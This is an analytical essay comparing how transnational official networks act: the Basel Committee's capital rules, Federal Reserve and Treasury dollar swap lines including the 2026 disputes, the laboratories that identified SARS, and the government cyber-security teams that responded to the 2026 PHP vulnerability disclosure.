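Pierre-Hugues Verdier, a law professor, thinks the trouble lies in the networks themselves. He summarised his case in *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009), a post on the law blog Opinio Juris. Regulators answer to politicians and courts at home, so they defend domestic interests abroad. They usually cannot trade a concession on another subject for one on capital, as leaders traded concessions on oil and government spending at Bonn in 1978. Negotiators therefore weaken the standard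 until everyone can accept it, or powerful countries impose the one they prefer. Afterwards each regulator is under pressure to apply the standard loosely, and the network cannot stop that. Verdier accepts that networks do well where interests converge, as in pursuing securities fraud across borders.

Oatley and Nabors (1998) argue in *Redistributive Cooperation* that the 1988 accord offered no joint gains, because American policymakers wanted to move income from Japanese banks to American ones. Other countries agreed, they say, only after the United States had used its financial market power to rule out keeping the existing rules. If they are right, the accord was more than a conflict over how to divide gains, since Japan would have been better off without it.

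Daniel Drezner, in *All Politics Is Global* (2007), gives the networks a smaller role. He argues that common standards work when the governments of the largest markets, chiefly the United States and the European Union, both want them. If those governments disagree, he argues, officials cannot make up for it, however well they know each other.

Defenders reply that critics compare networks with an ideal. Opinio Juris' *Response to Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009) asks whether treaties and courts fail any less often, and notes that bodies with grand mandates, such as the United Nations, are often inactive. It argues that specialists may see chances to coordinate that diplomats would miss, and that an agreement can still have value when everyone benefits from it. But it concedes that the Basel Committee was nearly silent during the financial crisis.

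Slaughter had used the Committee as an example of officials who can carry out at home what they agree abroad. Ethan Kapstein, who studied the 1988 accord for the special issue on epistemic communities, gave weight to both Anglo-American power and the supervisors' shared belief that banks needed more capital.

The critics better explain the speed of events in 1987. Supervisors had shared Kapstein's belief for years without producing a rule, then produced a draft within eleven months of the bilateral deal. Shared beliefs explain the design better than the speed, since the members already agreed on weighting assets by risk. Oatley and Nabors probably overstate Japan's loss, since Japan got the concession on share gains and also gained something from safer banks abroad. Oatley counts more than 100 countries that later adopted the standards, although some may have done so to keep their banks welcome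 in New York and London.

Slaughter's account fits what followed the 1988 accord. In September 1993 the Committee confirmed that Group of Ten banks with significant international business met the minimum, and no country had needed to ratify a treaty. Her account fits events since 2017 less well. American regulators can write the rules themselves but have produced two very different drafts, and European supervisors need legislation.

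The Committee began systematic reviews of national rules in 2012, and many countries corrected theirs, so Verdier's claim that networks cannot monitor their members is out of date. The Committee still cannot force members to comply. Its charter commits them to apply the standards in full, but the United States had not done so fourteen years later. Drezner's argument best explains the recent delays, because Britain and the EU both held back to see what the United States would do.

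### Emergency lending and rule-making

A swap line involves two central banks, lasts for a limited period and rarely causes a loss. A capital rule applies to competing banks in many countries for years, and a country that tightens first may lose business to the others. In October 2008, every day without dollars threatened the lenders' own markets as well as the borrowers'. But postponing a capital rule in a calm year usually does a regulator no immediate harm and gives it time to learn what foreign rivals intend.

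The number of countries explains some of the difference, since the Committee now has members from 28 jurisdictions. But the United States spent nine years on the last part of Basel III after the other members had consented, and that decision was up to three agencies of one government. Legal procedure adds months, because regulators must publish a rule and invite comments, which they do not have to do before opening a swap line. The American delay was much longer, mostly because of the dispute over how much capital banks should have.

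The same network has changed capital rules quickly when nobody had to bear a cost. On 27 March 2020, 18 days after the start of that month's dollar crisis, the governors and heads of supervision postponed the last part of Basel III by a year so that banks and supervisors could concentrate on the pandemic. This decision also needed agreement among many countries, but it spared banks a cost. The pandemic also gave everyone a reason to hurry, so the lack of conflict over who would bear the costs may not fully explain the speed.

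## Legal independence and the 2026 dispute over dollar lines for allies

In 2008 and 2020, the Fed lent hundreds of billions of dollars abroad without a vote in Congress or an order from the president. People usually defend a central bank's legal independence as a way to stop politicians from lowering interest rates before an election, but it also covers emergency loans to foreigners. This lending power came into dispute in 2026, when the US Treasury wanted dollar lines for allied governments and the incoming Fed chair told senators that the bank had a weaker claim to independence in international finance.

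### Who can open a swap line

The Federal Reserve Act of 1913 does not mention swap lines, so the Fed relies on section 14, which lets its twelve regional Reserve Banks buy and sell "cable transfers" at home or abroad, including with foreign banks. "Cable transfer" is an old name for a payment ordered by telegraph, often in a foreign currency, so the term covers exchanging dollars for euros. The section, reproduced in the Federal Reserve's *Section 14. Open-Market Operations*, also lets Reserve Banks hold accounts for foreign banks if the Fed's Board of Governors consents.

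Since June 1933, Reserve Bank officers may not negotiate with a foreign bank without the Board's permission, and the Reserve Bank must send the Board a full written report afterwards. Benjamin Strong had dealt with Montagu Norman much more freely in the 1920s. But Congress gave control over these negotiations to the Board, not to the Treasury.

*Central Bank Liquidity Swaps*, from Money, Banking and Financial Markets, explains that the FOMC decides whether to open a new line, because a swap changes the size of the Fed's balance sheet. The committee has delegated many later decisions so that a loan doesn't have to wait for a meeting.

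| Decision | Who takes it |
|---|---|
| Open a new swap line | The FOMC, which has twelve votes |
| Lend under an existing dollar line | The Fed's chair |
| Admit a central bank to the repurchase facility | The chair, the vice chair and the president of the New York Fed |
| Lend from the Treasury's own fund | The Treasury secretary, with the president's approval |

An older copy of the Federal Reserve's foreign currency rules requires the chair to approve every drawing on a dollar line in advance. The full committee can take back any authority it has delegated.

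Central banks with such powers can move fast. According to the Yale New Bagehot Project's *United States*, the Fed opened a dollar line for the ECB on 12 September 2001, the day after the attacks, and the ECB drew on it the same day. Neither bank needed a minister's signature. Each central bank may also deny any request to draw on the standing lines at any time, according to the Federal Reserve's FAQ on them.

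The Treasury has overall responsibility for American international financial policy. The FOMC's rules have long required the Fed's chair to keep the Treasury secretary informed about foreign currency operations and to consult him on policy, but not to ask his permission. Nathan Sheets, a former Fed official, thought in April 2025 that the White House could not simply end the swap lines. He told Ryser, in *Fed Firm On Swap Lines, If Independent*, that the Fed would "scream bloody murder" if anyone used them as leverage. He was probably right about the law, but the chair approves each loan and can also decide how strongly to object.

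The ECB has stronger legal protection than the Fed. The European Union's treaties forbid it to take instructions from governments, and its statute lets it lend to foreign central banks. Member states could change this only through a treaty amendment that all of them ratified, while Congress can change the Fed's powers with an ordinary law. The Bank of Japan has been legally independent since 1998, but its statute requires it to stay in close contact with the government so that their policies are compatible. In Japan, as in the United States, the finance ministry decides whether to trade currencies to influence the exchange rate, and the central bank carries out the trades as its agent.

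### The Treasury lends to Argentina

The Treasury can lend dollars abroad without the Fed through its Exchange Stabilization Fund, which dates from 1934. The original law, which Tooze quotes in *Chartbook 443*, lets the Treasury secretary deal in gold, foreign exchange and credit with the president's approval. Congress does not vote on individual loans.

In the autumn of 2025, investors were selling the Argentine peso ahead of legislative elections. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 24 September that he was negotiating a $20 billion swap with Argentina's central bank, and on 9 October he announced that the terms were final. The party of President Javier Milei, an ideological ally of Donald Trump, then won about 40% of the vote. The United States had last lent to a foreign government from the Treasury's Exchange Stabilization Fund in 2002, when Uruguay received $1.5 billion, according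 to the Atlantic Council's *What swap, Gulf?*.

Bessent took fifteen days to go from his public offer to the final terms of the Argentine swap, which was slower than the Fed in March 2020 but much faster than the 119 days the ECB waited for its first line in 2007. A political appointee can evidently lend quickly if he needs only the president's approval. The swap therefore supports a narrower version of the argument about independence, that lending is faster when fewer people must agree, whether or not they answer to politicians.

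*Bankers' Trust* describes another quick decision between politicians. Early in 2022, European officials were waiting for Janet Yellen, the Treasury secretary, to finish checking the details of sanctions against Russia. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, asked Mario Draghi, Italy's prime minister, to settle the details with Yellen, and the two agreed by that evening. Neither was still a central banker, but their relationship from when Yellen ran the Fed and Draghi ran the ECB may have helped.

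The Treasury's fund is much too small to replace the Fed. It was worth about $218 billion in 2026, but most of that consisted of special drawing rights, a reserve asset created by the IMF that is harder to turn into a loan. The Atlantic Council counted $23.5 billion in Treasury securities and $19.3 billion in foreign currencies and securities. Mexico also had a $9 billion agreement with the fund. If Argentina and Mexico both borrowed the full amount, the Treasury would have

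$23.5 billion + $19.3 billion − $20 billion − $9 billion = $13.8 billion

left for everyone else. The Fed's swap lending peaked at $449 billion in 2020, more than ten times what the fund could easily use before any loans.

### The Gulf states ask for dollars

The United States and Israel were at war with Iran in the spring of 2026, and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz had cut Gulf states off from much of their oil income. In April Khaled Mohamed Balama, governor of the central bank of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), suggested a swap line to Bessent and to Treasury and Fed officials in Washington. The Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Asks U.S. for a Wartime Financial Lifeline*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal report, describes the approach as preliminary. Emirati officials argued that Trump's decision to attack had drawn their country into the war. They also said they might have to sell oil for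 Chinese yuan if they ran short of dollars.

On 22 April Bessent told a Senate subcommittee that many Gulf allies and some Asian ones had asked for swap lines, according to Treasury and Risk. He said the lines were meant to keep dollar markets orderly and prevent disorderly sales of American assets. *Bessent Casts Potential New Swap Lines as Boost to Dollar’s Role* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reported that he argued online two days later that more lines would strengthen the dollar's dominance. He seems to have had this second reason first, since in July 2025, before the war, he had told Bloomberg that the Treasury would probably open lines with many countries that had none with the Fed.

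The UAE did not obviously need the money, since its central bank had about $270 billion in foreign reserves. Tooze contrasts the UAE with South Korea in 2008, whose banks were large compared with the country's official reserves. Fitzgerald writes in *What are currency swap lines and how do they work?* that the UAE could also, in theory, exchange its Treasury securities for dollars through the Fed's repurchase facility. The UAE's trade minister, Thani Al Zeyoudi, called a swap line "an elite matter" and said it was not about a bailout. Brad Setser of the Council on Foreign Relations told Axios, in *Why Gulf countries are seeking dollar help*, that the Emiratis were signalling their unhappiness at bearing the costs of an American decision.

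The case for the request is stronger than this suggests. The Fed agreed its standing lines in 2013, when none of its partners was in an emergency, and they were useful in 2020 because they already existed. A country therefore needs to arrange a line before it runs out of dollars. A shortage is also more dangerous for the Gulf states because their currencies are fixed to the dollar, and central banks first used swap lines in the 1960s to defend fixed exchange rates.

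Critics objected mainly to a line from the Fed. *US-UAE swap would be political, not financial* (2026), an article from the central banking think tank OMFIF, argued that the Fed had lent to emerging economies in 2008 and 2020 only to calm widespread stress, and only to the best performers. Researchers at the Peterson Institute for International Economics published a similar warning on 15 June. *Trump turned the dollar into a foreign policy tool* (Bove, 2026) quotes their view that a Fed line to enhance a favoured ally's prestige would take the bank "far out of its previously accepted lane". They wanted loans with a geopolitical purpose to come from the Treasury's limited fund instead.

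Politics also played a part in the Fed's earlier choices. Axios' *How a swap line for Persian Gulf allies* found no explicit geopolitical reasoning in the FOMC's transcripts from 2007 and 2008. But Bernanke consulted the secretary of state about lines for Brazil, Mexico, Singapore and South Korea, which suggests he thought foreign policy was relevant. At that time, Fed officials looked first for financial risks to the United States and then checked for political objections, whereas in 2026 the political interest seems to have come first.

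American officials told the Wall Street Journal that the FOMC was unlikely to approve a line for the UAE. By mid-June the UAE had no deal with either the Fed or the Treasury, and neither seems to have announced one by December 2026.

### Kevin Warsh's distinction

At his confirmation hearing on 21 April 2026, Kevin Warsh, who was a Fed governor under Bernanke, said that the Fed would play a supporting role to Bessent in keeping the financial system safe, because that work lay outside monetary policy. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked him whether the Fed could disagree with the Treasury about swap lines. In a written answer quoted in *US Fed officials propose prolonging dollar swap lines to underpin stability* (O'Donnell, 2026), Warsh said that the Fed's independence was greatest in monetary policy and that its officials were "not entitled to the same special deference" in international finance,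 where they would work with the administration and Congress.

Warsh was partly describing existing practice, since the Treasury leads on international finance and the Fed consults it. But he did not say whether the Fed could refuse a Treasury request, which was what Warren wanted to know. Monetary policy and swap lending are also hard to separate. When European banks sought dollars in New York in 2007, they pushed the overnight rate away from the Fed's target, so the Fed had a monetary reason to lend to the ECB.

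His answer unsettled central bankers in Europe, according to O'Donnell. At the FOMC's meeting on 28 and 29 April, a few participants suggested renewing the standing lines for more than a year at a time. They cited financial stability, but a longer term would also have given a new chair fewer chances to let a line lapse.

Warsh took office in May. In September the Fed raised its interest rate to 4%, although Trump had repeatedly asked for cuts (The American Conservative, *As Bessent Muscles Bank of Japan*). The increase fits the distinction Warsh had drawn, but it is weak evidence of how he would treat an unwelcome request for dollars.

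A harder case arose that summer, when Japan wanted to support the yen by selling dollars to buy its own currency. It owned more than $1 trillion in foreign reserves, mostly Treasury securities, but selling large amounts of these would have raised the US government's borrowing costs. Japan could instead borrow dollars against them through the Fed's repurchase facility, which lent up to $60 billion to each central bank. On 2 August Bessent called for a higher limit in the coming months. He said this was reasonable because the bond market had grown since the facility began, according to Reuters' *US Treasury’s Bessent* (2026).

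The sums were large enough for the limit to matter. Japan's finance ministry spent 15.4 trillion yen (about $96 billion at 160 yen to the dollar) on intervention between July and September, according to CNA's *US Treasury bought yen in July*. The US Treasury bought only about $0.5 billion worth of yen on 31 July, paying with euros from its fund.

Money, Banking and Financial Markets' *The FIMA Cap and the Fed's Balance Sheet* (2026) argues that a higher limit on the Fed's FIMA facility would give a foreign government short-term control over the size of the Fed's balance sheet. The Fed created the facility to relieve dollar shortages, not to finance exchange-rate policy. Bessent's supporters could answer that US government bonds secure the loans and the Fed built the facility partly to prevent forced sales of those bonds. Three officials could have approved the change unless a majority of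 the FOMC objected. The Fed does not seem to have announced a higher limit by December.

Fed officials had argued about such requests before. In early 1995 the Treasury wanted the Fed's help with a rescue of Mexico. Alfred Broaddus, the president of the Richmond Fed, accepted that the plan was legal but called it "a raid on our independence", because in substance it was government spending. The committee agreed to it. A central bank can give up some of its independence without a change in the law.

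### The governors defend Powell

On 11 January 2026 Fed Chair Jerome Powell disclosed that the Justice Department had served the Fed with subpoenas and threatened him with criminal charges over his testimony to Congress about building renovations. He called this a pretext for pressuring the Fed over interest rates. Two days later, foreign central bankers published a joint statement of "full solidarity" with him and the Fed. The first signatories were the heads of the ECB and of the central banks of Britain, Canada, Switzerland, Sweden, Denmark, Australia, South Korea and Brazil, along with the general manager and board chair of the BIS. Others signed later. The governor of the Bank of Japan was not among the first signatories.

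The statement is good evidence that the governors share a professional norm. They agreed within two days to comment on another country's domestic politics, which central bankers normally avoid, and some risked annoying their own governments. But they also had an interest in the outcome, because all nine central banks in the first group had received dollar lines from the Fed in both 2008 and 2020 and would need the Fed to be able to lend again.

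A statement was also much easier to agree on than a loan. It cost no money and needed no legislation, and a governor who disliked it could stay out without stopping the others. But it had no force in American law. The governors could not end an investigation, extend Powell's term as chair beyond May, or choose his successor. Their shared norm also did not oblige Warsh to treat swap lines as they did.

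### Who should decide?

A swap line is a foreign loan by a public body, and unelected officials choose who receives it. In 2008 the Fed opened lines for fourteen central banks and turned away at least seven countries, and citizens on either side had no say. The FOMC's full discussion became public only five years later. *Bankers' Trust* cites the economist Milton Friedman's 1962 warning that a system of this kind was "rule by men and not by law". Independence makes the problem worse if the governors prefer to lend to people they know.

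This objection is strongest when the borrower may not repay. The Fed can lend to the ECB without much risk to taxpayers, but a loan to a government with a history of default is closer to public spending, which Congress is supposed to control. The Treasury's fund may not solve this problem. Voters can punish a president for a bad loan, but neither Congress nor any committee has to approve it. The FOMC at least publishes its votes and minutes.

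Those who want to keep politicians out of the decision argue that borrowers would need larger reserves if they could not predict it. Suppose that a central bank might need $100 billion in a crisis and sees a 10% chance that Washington would refuse. The average shortfall is only $10 billion, but a refusal would leave the bank $100 billion short, so to be safe it would have to hold that much in extra reserves. If the reserves earn one percentage point less than they cost to finance, holding them costs $1 billion a year, even if Washington never refuses.

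A few central bankers and economists take the risk seriously. The Harvard economist Kenneth Rogoff told Reuters that the Trump administration could use swap lines as leverage, for instance against Mexico in a tariff dispute. European officials have discussed pooling the dollars held by central banks outside the United States. A pool would need an agreement on who contributes and who may borrow, and only the Fed could create more dollars.

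Finance officials can act quickly without legal independence. Bessent moved quickly on Argentina, and the Bank of England was taking orders from ministers when it raised $3 billion in a day in 1964. Independence matters less for speed than for whether a country can count on a loan when its government is out of favour in Washington. Congress could take more control without adding another approval step during a crisis by writing the criteria for swap lines into law and leaving each loan to the Fed. But legislators would have to foresee which countries might matter, and even the Fed's staff had to improvise their tests for emerging economies in October 2008.

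## Outside finance: the SARS laboratories and the computer emergency teams

In 2003 a group of laboratories took only a month to establish which virus causes SARS. Within about a day of a leak in October 2026, security agencies in Europe, North America and Australia warned the public about flaws in the software behind most websites. Virologists and computer security officials have no dollars to lend, and most of them work for agencies that answer to a minister. Their speed suggests that a network can act quickly without the legal independence and credit lines that central bankers have.

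### Eleven laboratories in nine countries

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) is a pneumonia that spread from southern China in the winter of 2002–03. The World Health Organization (WHO) issued a global alert on 12 March 2003, after hospital staff in Hanoi and Hong Kong fell ill. On 17 March it brought together eleven laboratories in nine countries to find the cause. Klaus Stöhr, a virologist who ran WHO's influenza programme, coordinated them from Geneva.

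WHO could not give the laboratories orders, but it provided a daily conference call and a secure website where they posted microscope pictures, test methods and results. The laboratories also sent each other samples. They would have needed dozens of bilateral agreements, like the swap lines between central banks, to share all this in pairs, because eleven laboratories form 55 pairs.

The laboratories needed evidence from each other's patients as well as each other's ideas, because a microbe found in a sick person may have nothing to do with the disease. In the first days, German and Hong Kong laboratories reported particles that looked like a paramyxovirus, from the family that includes measles, but other laboratories could not find it consistently. Meanwhile, teams at the University of Hong Kong and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) each grew an unknown coronavirus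 from patients' samples. The CDC announced its finding on 24 March, a week after the network began.

Proof took another three weeks. Laboratories in several countries tested whether their own patients had developed antibodies to the new virus and whether healthy people had none. Scientists in Rotterdam infected macaques with the virus, and the animals developed a similar pneumonia. On 16 April WHO announced that the coronavirus caused SARS, 30 days after the network began and 35 days after the global alert. By then the network had thirteen laboratories in ten countries.

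Scientists took about three years to agree on the cause of AIDS, from the first reports in 1981 to 1984, and French and American teams then fought for years over the credit. AIDS researchers had much poorer tools, and HIV is harder to connect with its disease because people fall ill years after infection, so cooperation can explain only part of the difference in speed. The SARS laboratories were rivals too, but they could share results every day and still get credit for their own work. Three groups published their own papers in the second week of April, before the official announcement, and some applied for patents.

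The SARS network also had something like a standing agreement, because several of its laboratories belonged to the international network of influenza laboratories that WHO had run since 1952. Stöhr therefore knew whom to call and which laboratories could handle a dangerous virus.

Hospitals and health departments stopped the epidemic by isolating patients and tracing their contacts. The rapid discovery of the virus helped less, because the first tests missed many patients early in their illness and no vaccine was ready when WHO declared the outbreak contained on 5 July.

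### What Chinese officials withheld

The earliest known patient fell ill in Guangdong province on 16 November 2002. Provincial experts described an unusual pneumonia in a confidential report on 23 January 2003. China's health ministry told WHO about 305 cases and five deaths on 11 February, after WHO asked about rumours. That was 87 days after the first known case and 19 days after the experts' report. The 19 days are a fairer measure of the delay, because nobody could have recognised a new disease from one patient.

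The ministry then declared the outbreak under control. WHO experts who reached Beijing in March had to wait until early April for permission to visit Guangdong. A retired military surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, wrote to the media that Beijing's hospitals had far more cases than the government admitted. On 20 April the government raised its count for the city from 37 to 339 and dismissed both the health minister and the mayor. This fits Slaughter's remark that officials need at least the tolerance of the head of state, since Chinese doctors could report openly only after the country's leaders changed their minds.

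Identifying the virus took 83 days instead of 30 if the count starts with the report of 23 January. Chinese scientists might have done it sooner on their own. Martin Enserink reported in *Science* that July that military researchers in Beijing had seen coronavirus particles in late February. They kept quiet because a respected senior scientist had already announced that the cause was chlamydia, a bacterium. Reputation slowed the work there because contradicting him was riskier for the researchers than saying nothing.

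### Two years for new health regulations

China had broken no treaty by staying silent. The International Health Regulations, which dated from 1969, required governments to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. WHO's members had asked for a revision in 1995, but it made little progress until SARS. In May 2003 the members set up a working group to negotiate the text, and they adopted new regulations on 23 May 2005, 26 months after the global alert. The regulations took effect on 15 June 2007, more than four years after the alert.

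The new regulations cover any event that may become an international health emergency. A government has 48 hours to assess such an event and another 24 hours to notify WHO. WHO may also act on reports from other sources. It can ask a government to confirm them and expect a first reply within 24 hours. WHO's director-general can declare an international emergency even if the affected country disagrees.

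Governments had reasons to bargain over this, because a country that reports an outbreak honestly may lose trade and tourists while other countries gain from the warning. In April 2003 WHO advised travellers to avoid Toronto, then withdrew the advice within a week, after Canada protested. As with bank capital rules, the costs fell unevenly and would recur for years. But the regulations bound every member that did not reject them within 18 months, so WHO avoided the delay of waiting for nearly two hundred parliaments to approve them.

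The regulations could not force a government to share what it knew. In early January 2020 several Chinese laboratories had the genetic sequence of the virus that causes COVID-19. Zhang Yongzhen's team in Shanghai published it on 11 January without official permission, and the authorities closed his laboratory the next day for "rectification". Laboratories abroad had been waiting for the sequence, and they began designing tests within days of its unauthorised release.

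In 2007 Indonesia openly stopped sending bird flu samples to WHO's influenza laboratories, complaining that foreign companies used them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. WHO's members did not agree on terms for sharing samples and benefits until 2011. The laboratory network had decades of shared practice, but its members could not settle a dispute over who should benefit from the samples.

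### What computer emergency teams do

In November 1988 a self-copying program, the Morris worm, disabled thousands of computers on the early internet, and the people trying to stop it had no reliable way to reach each other. The US Defense Department then paid for the first computer emergency response team, at Carnegie Mellon University. Most countries now have at least one such team, often inside a larger security agency. The teams collect reports of attacks, warn the organisations at risk and help them recover. They have had an international association, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, since 1990.

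The teams share a few tools. Each publicly listed flaw has its own number, so officials in Canberra and The Hague know they are discussing the same one. A common formula rates each flaw's severity from 0 to 10. Colour codes on warnings show how widely recipients may share them, from red (named people only) to clear (everyone). Security researchers who find a flaw usually tell the software's developers privately and agree on an embargo, keeping the flaw secret until a repair (a patch) is ready, because publishing earlier would help attackers more than users.

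An embargo is no use when attackers find the flaw first. This happened in September 2026 with two flaws in NetScaler, a product of the American company Citrix that lets employees log in to company networks remotely. On a Saturday, before Citrix or government authorities had published any guidance, security firms and officials telephoned organisations and told them to disconnect their servers at once. TechCentral.ie cites researchers who said the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre had issued warnings just before the global alerts. Citrix published a bulletin on Sunday, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said it was coordinating a response with partners.

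More than 20,000 NetScaler systems were exposed, but researchers said the confirmed break-ins were not widespread. The company published its bulletin about a day after the first warnings. The true response time was longer, because attackers were already inside some systems when the phone calls began. It is unclear how the Dutch centre knew so early and whether other agencies had agreed to its warning.

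### A secret kept for ten weeks

PHP is a free programming language that runs on the servers of about 70% of websites. In 2026 researchers found two flaws in it that could let a stranger take control of a server without a password. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) dates the discovery to 11 August, when a researcher at the security company Calif worked out how to exploit a weakness that the PHP Foundation had known about since 2024. He was using an AI model from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Wiz, another security company, found the flaws independently.

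The repair required major changes to PHP and came 71 days later. PHP's maintainers, OpenAI and several security firms kept the flaws secret while they prepared the patch and built filters to block attacks. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes the company as leading this coalition, though it credits the maintainers with the repair. Companies that distribute the Linux operating system received the patch early.

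Responders contacted governments fairly late in the sequence. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a five-stage process that OpenAI later proposed, based on the PHP response. The first stage involves the maintainers and researchers who confirm the flaw, the second adds companies that need time to prepare, and the third adds governments. For PHP, responders contacted CISA, two White House offices and international partners whom OpenAI did not name. Under the proposal, maintainers make the final decision on who is told early, and the criteria are an organisation's protective role, the time it needs and its ability to keep a secret.

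On 20 October someone posted the flaws' identifying numbers on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. PHP's security team announced that a patch would follow at 14:00 UTC the next day. *PHP servers face two 9.2-rated flaws that let attackers run code* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it was out by 13:30. Tom's Hardware reports that the team had brought the release forward from 22 October, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* treats the 21st as the original date. Time zones may explain the discrepancy, because 14:00 UTC on 21 October was already the 22nd in Sydney.

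### Coordinated or merely simultaneous?

CERT-EU, the team that protects the European Union's own institutions, published its advisory at 20:33 on 20 October, 17 hours before the patch (or 19, if the timestamp is in Brussels time). It advised organisations that could not patch immediately to consider disconnecting the affected systems from public networks. The Australian and British agencies also warned the public before the patch came out. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects American ones, issued its warning on 21 October. The FBI followed within hours, and CISA published advice the same day.

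These agencies gave nearly the same advice, partly in the same words. CERT-EU's *Critical Vulnerabilities in PHP* (2026) and the British statement quoted in ITPro's *Update issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities* both address cases "where immediate remediation is not feasible". Officials may have shared drafts, or the British may have read the earlier text. The FBI referred its readers to CERT-EU's advisory, according to NDTV Profit's *PHP Vulnerability*.

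Agencies also shared some information privately. The Dutch government told parliament on 22 October that its cyber centre had learned of the flaws from an international partner, according to 1848.nl's *Kwetsbaarheden in Hypertext Preprocessor (PHP)* (2026). *Cyber security centre warns PHP hacking situation could worsen* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the centre's first signs of successful attacks also came through its international network, although the centre was still checking them.

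Other evidence suggests that each agency was reacting to public news. CERT-EU's advisory cites PHP's notice and two social media posts as its sources. iTnews' *Critical flaws strike PHP as disclosure embargo is broken* (2026) quotes the Australian alert as referring to media reports. Either these agencies had not heard about the flaws in advance, or they could not say so. Malaysia had two sets of advice. *NACSA Urges Local Organisations To Immediately Patch Internet-Facing PHP Systems* (2026) reports that the country's cyber coordination centre referred those who could not patch to temporary measures, while its emergency response team recommended taking the systems offline.

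The agencies also disagreed about the danger. *Governments across Europe take sites offline over PHP security flaws* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Belgium's foreign ministry took its websites down on 21 October after reports of attacks, although the national cyber centre had recorded none on Belgian sites. CISA said that day that it had seen no exploitation, and it added the flaws to its list of exploited flaws only on 26 October. In the Netherlands, the websites of the Port of Rotterdam and many hospitals had gone offline for a time after the warnings. On 23 October the Dutch centre said that the flaws were complicated to exploit and that large-scale abuse was less likely than it had thought, according to Nieuws.nl's *NCSC* (2026).

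The national agencies therefore shared information but mostly acted in parallel, and they do not seem to have made a joint decision whose response time could be measured. The maintainers and their partners made the main joint decision, which was to release the patch on an agreed date. A later episode suggests that officials take longer to issue a collective statement than separate warnings. After a wave of cyber incidents on 1 and 2 November, five European bodies, including the EU's network of emergency teams, issued a joint warning that WAM (2026) reported on 5 November. In October, the same officials' national agencies had issued their separate warnings within hours.

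### The attackers' clock

Cloudflare, which filters traffic for a large share of the world's websites, counted attempts to exploit the PHP flaws. *AI Found Catastrophic Vulnerabilities in PHP* (Richter, 2026) quotes figures from Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, and relays Amazon's account of the first attempts. The dates below are in UTC.

| When | Defenders | Attackers |
|---|---|---|
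| 17 October | Embargo in force | One attempt against an Amazon decoy server |
| 20 October | PHP's notice and CERT-EU's advisory | Leaked details spread |
| 21 October, about 02:00 | Patch not yet public | First working attack code that Amazon found that day |
| 21 October, 13:30 | Patch released | Thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement |
| 45 minutes after the announcement | Operators begin to patch | Tens of thousands of attempts |
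| Two hours after it | Patching continues | Hundreds of thousands |
| By that night in the United States | NSA, FBI and CISA warnings out | Millions |
| 29 October | Deadline for US federal agencies to patch | |

The attempts did not necessarily succeed, and some may have come from researchers checking for vulnerable servers. Cloudflare also sells protection against such attacks. Even if most of the attempts failed, the contrast with the official deadline is large. According to ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed*, CISA gave civilian federal agencies until 29 October, eight days after the patch and three days after it had listed the flaws as exploited. CISA had advised organisations on 21 October to patch immediately or go offline, so the deadline was a backstop for those that had done neither.

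A warning or a patch works only when somebody acts on it. If the owners of 99% of a million vulnerable servers install a patch on the first day, 10,000 servers remain vulnerable, and a program that makes ten attempts a second can try them all in 17 minutes. A swap line does not have this problem, because two central banks can make the dollars available and the banks that need them come to the auction.

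The filters worked more like a swap line. Cloudflare could protect many customers who had not yet patched by adding one rule, and the private coalition had prepared such protections before the announcement. But Cloudflare's technology chief called them only a stopgap in The Straits Times' *Patch or go dark*.

### The broken embargo

Chainguard, a company that supplies secured versions of free software, agreed to the embargo but released its fixes early. Releasing a fix can help attackers, who can compare the old and new code to see what changed. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, apologised but said he had believed attackers were already using the flaws. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argues that the reports Lorenc relied on do not hold up. Amazon's record of an attempt on 17 October somewhat supports his suspicion, but one attempt against a decoy is weak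 evidence for abandoning ten weeks of work by others.

The PHP Foundation's director, Elizabeth Barron, said Chainguard had disappointed the foundation but she hoped to rebuild trust and keep cooperating, according to 24 Chasa's *Изкуственият интелект откри критичен пропуск в програмния език PHP*, a Bulgarian report based on POLITICO's coverage. Trust seems to work similarly in Basel. Nobody can fine a firm for breaking an informal embargo, but the maintainers can leave it out next time, and a security company that hears about flaws last is worth less to its customers. The threat of exclusion seems to have kept most participants quiet for over two months. It did not prevent the leak, which took only one person among many, and nobody has established who told the attacker of 17 October.

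### Who needs whose consent

These networks weaken the argument that technical officials need legal independence to act quickly. CISA is part of an American government department and the NSA belongs to the Pentagon, yet both warned the public on the day of the patch. They could do so because publishing a warning requires no foreign consent and costs an agency almost nothing. The website owners bear the cost of going offline, and each decides separately whether to do it. Similarly, each SARS laboratory could run its tests without waiting for the others and could still use any result it shared.

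Shared methods fit the evidence better. The laboratories agreed on what would count as proof, so a wrong lead such as the paramyxovirus delayed them by days instead of months. The security agencies used the same numbers and severity scores, which meant the FBI could refer Americans to a European advisory without translating it into its own terms. But shared methods did not lead to agreement about the danger, as the Belgian and Dutch reactions show.

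Both networks depended on people outside them for information. The laboratories could not start until samples and reports reached them, and the security agencies learned about PHP when the maintainers, OpenAI or a leaker let them. In finance, by contrast, the Fed holds the scarce resource and belongs to the network, so its officials can decide to share it.

A member of a network may also keep a secret for its own use. The NSA knew of a serious flaw in Microsoft Windows for years and used it for spying. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, and the tool for exploiting the flaw appeared online a month later. In May, 59 days after the patch, criminals used the tool to spread WannaCry, which locked computers in British hospitals. Agencies in other countries now have to rely on warnings from the NSA, knowing that it may keep some flaws to itself.

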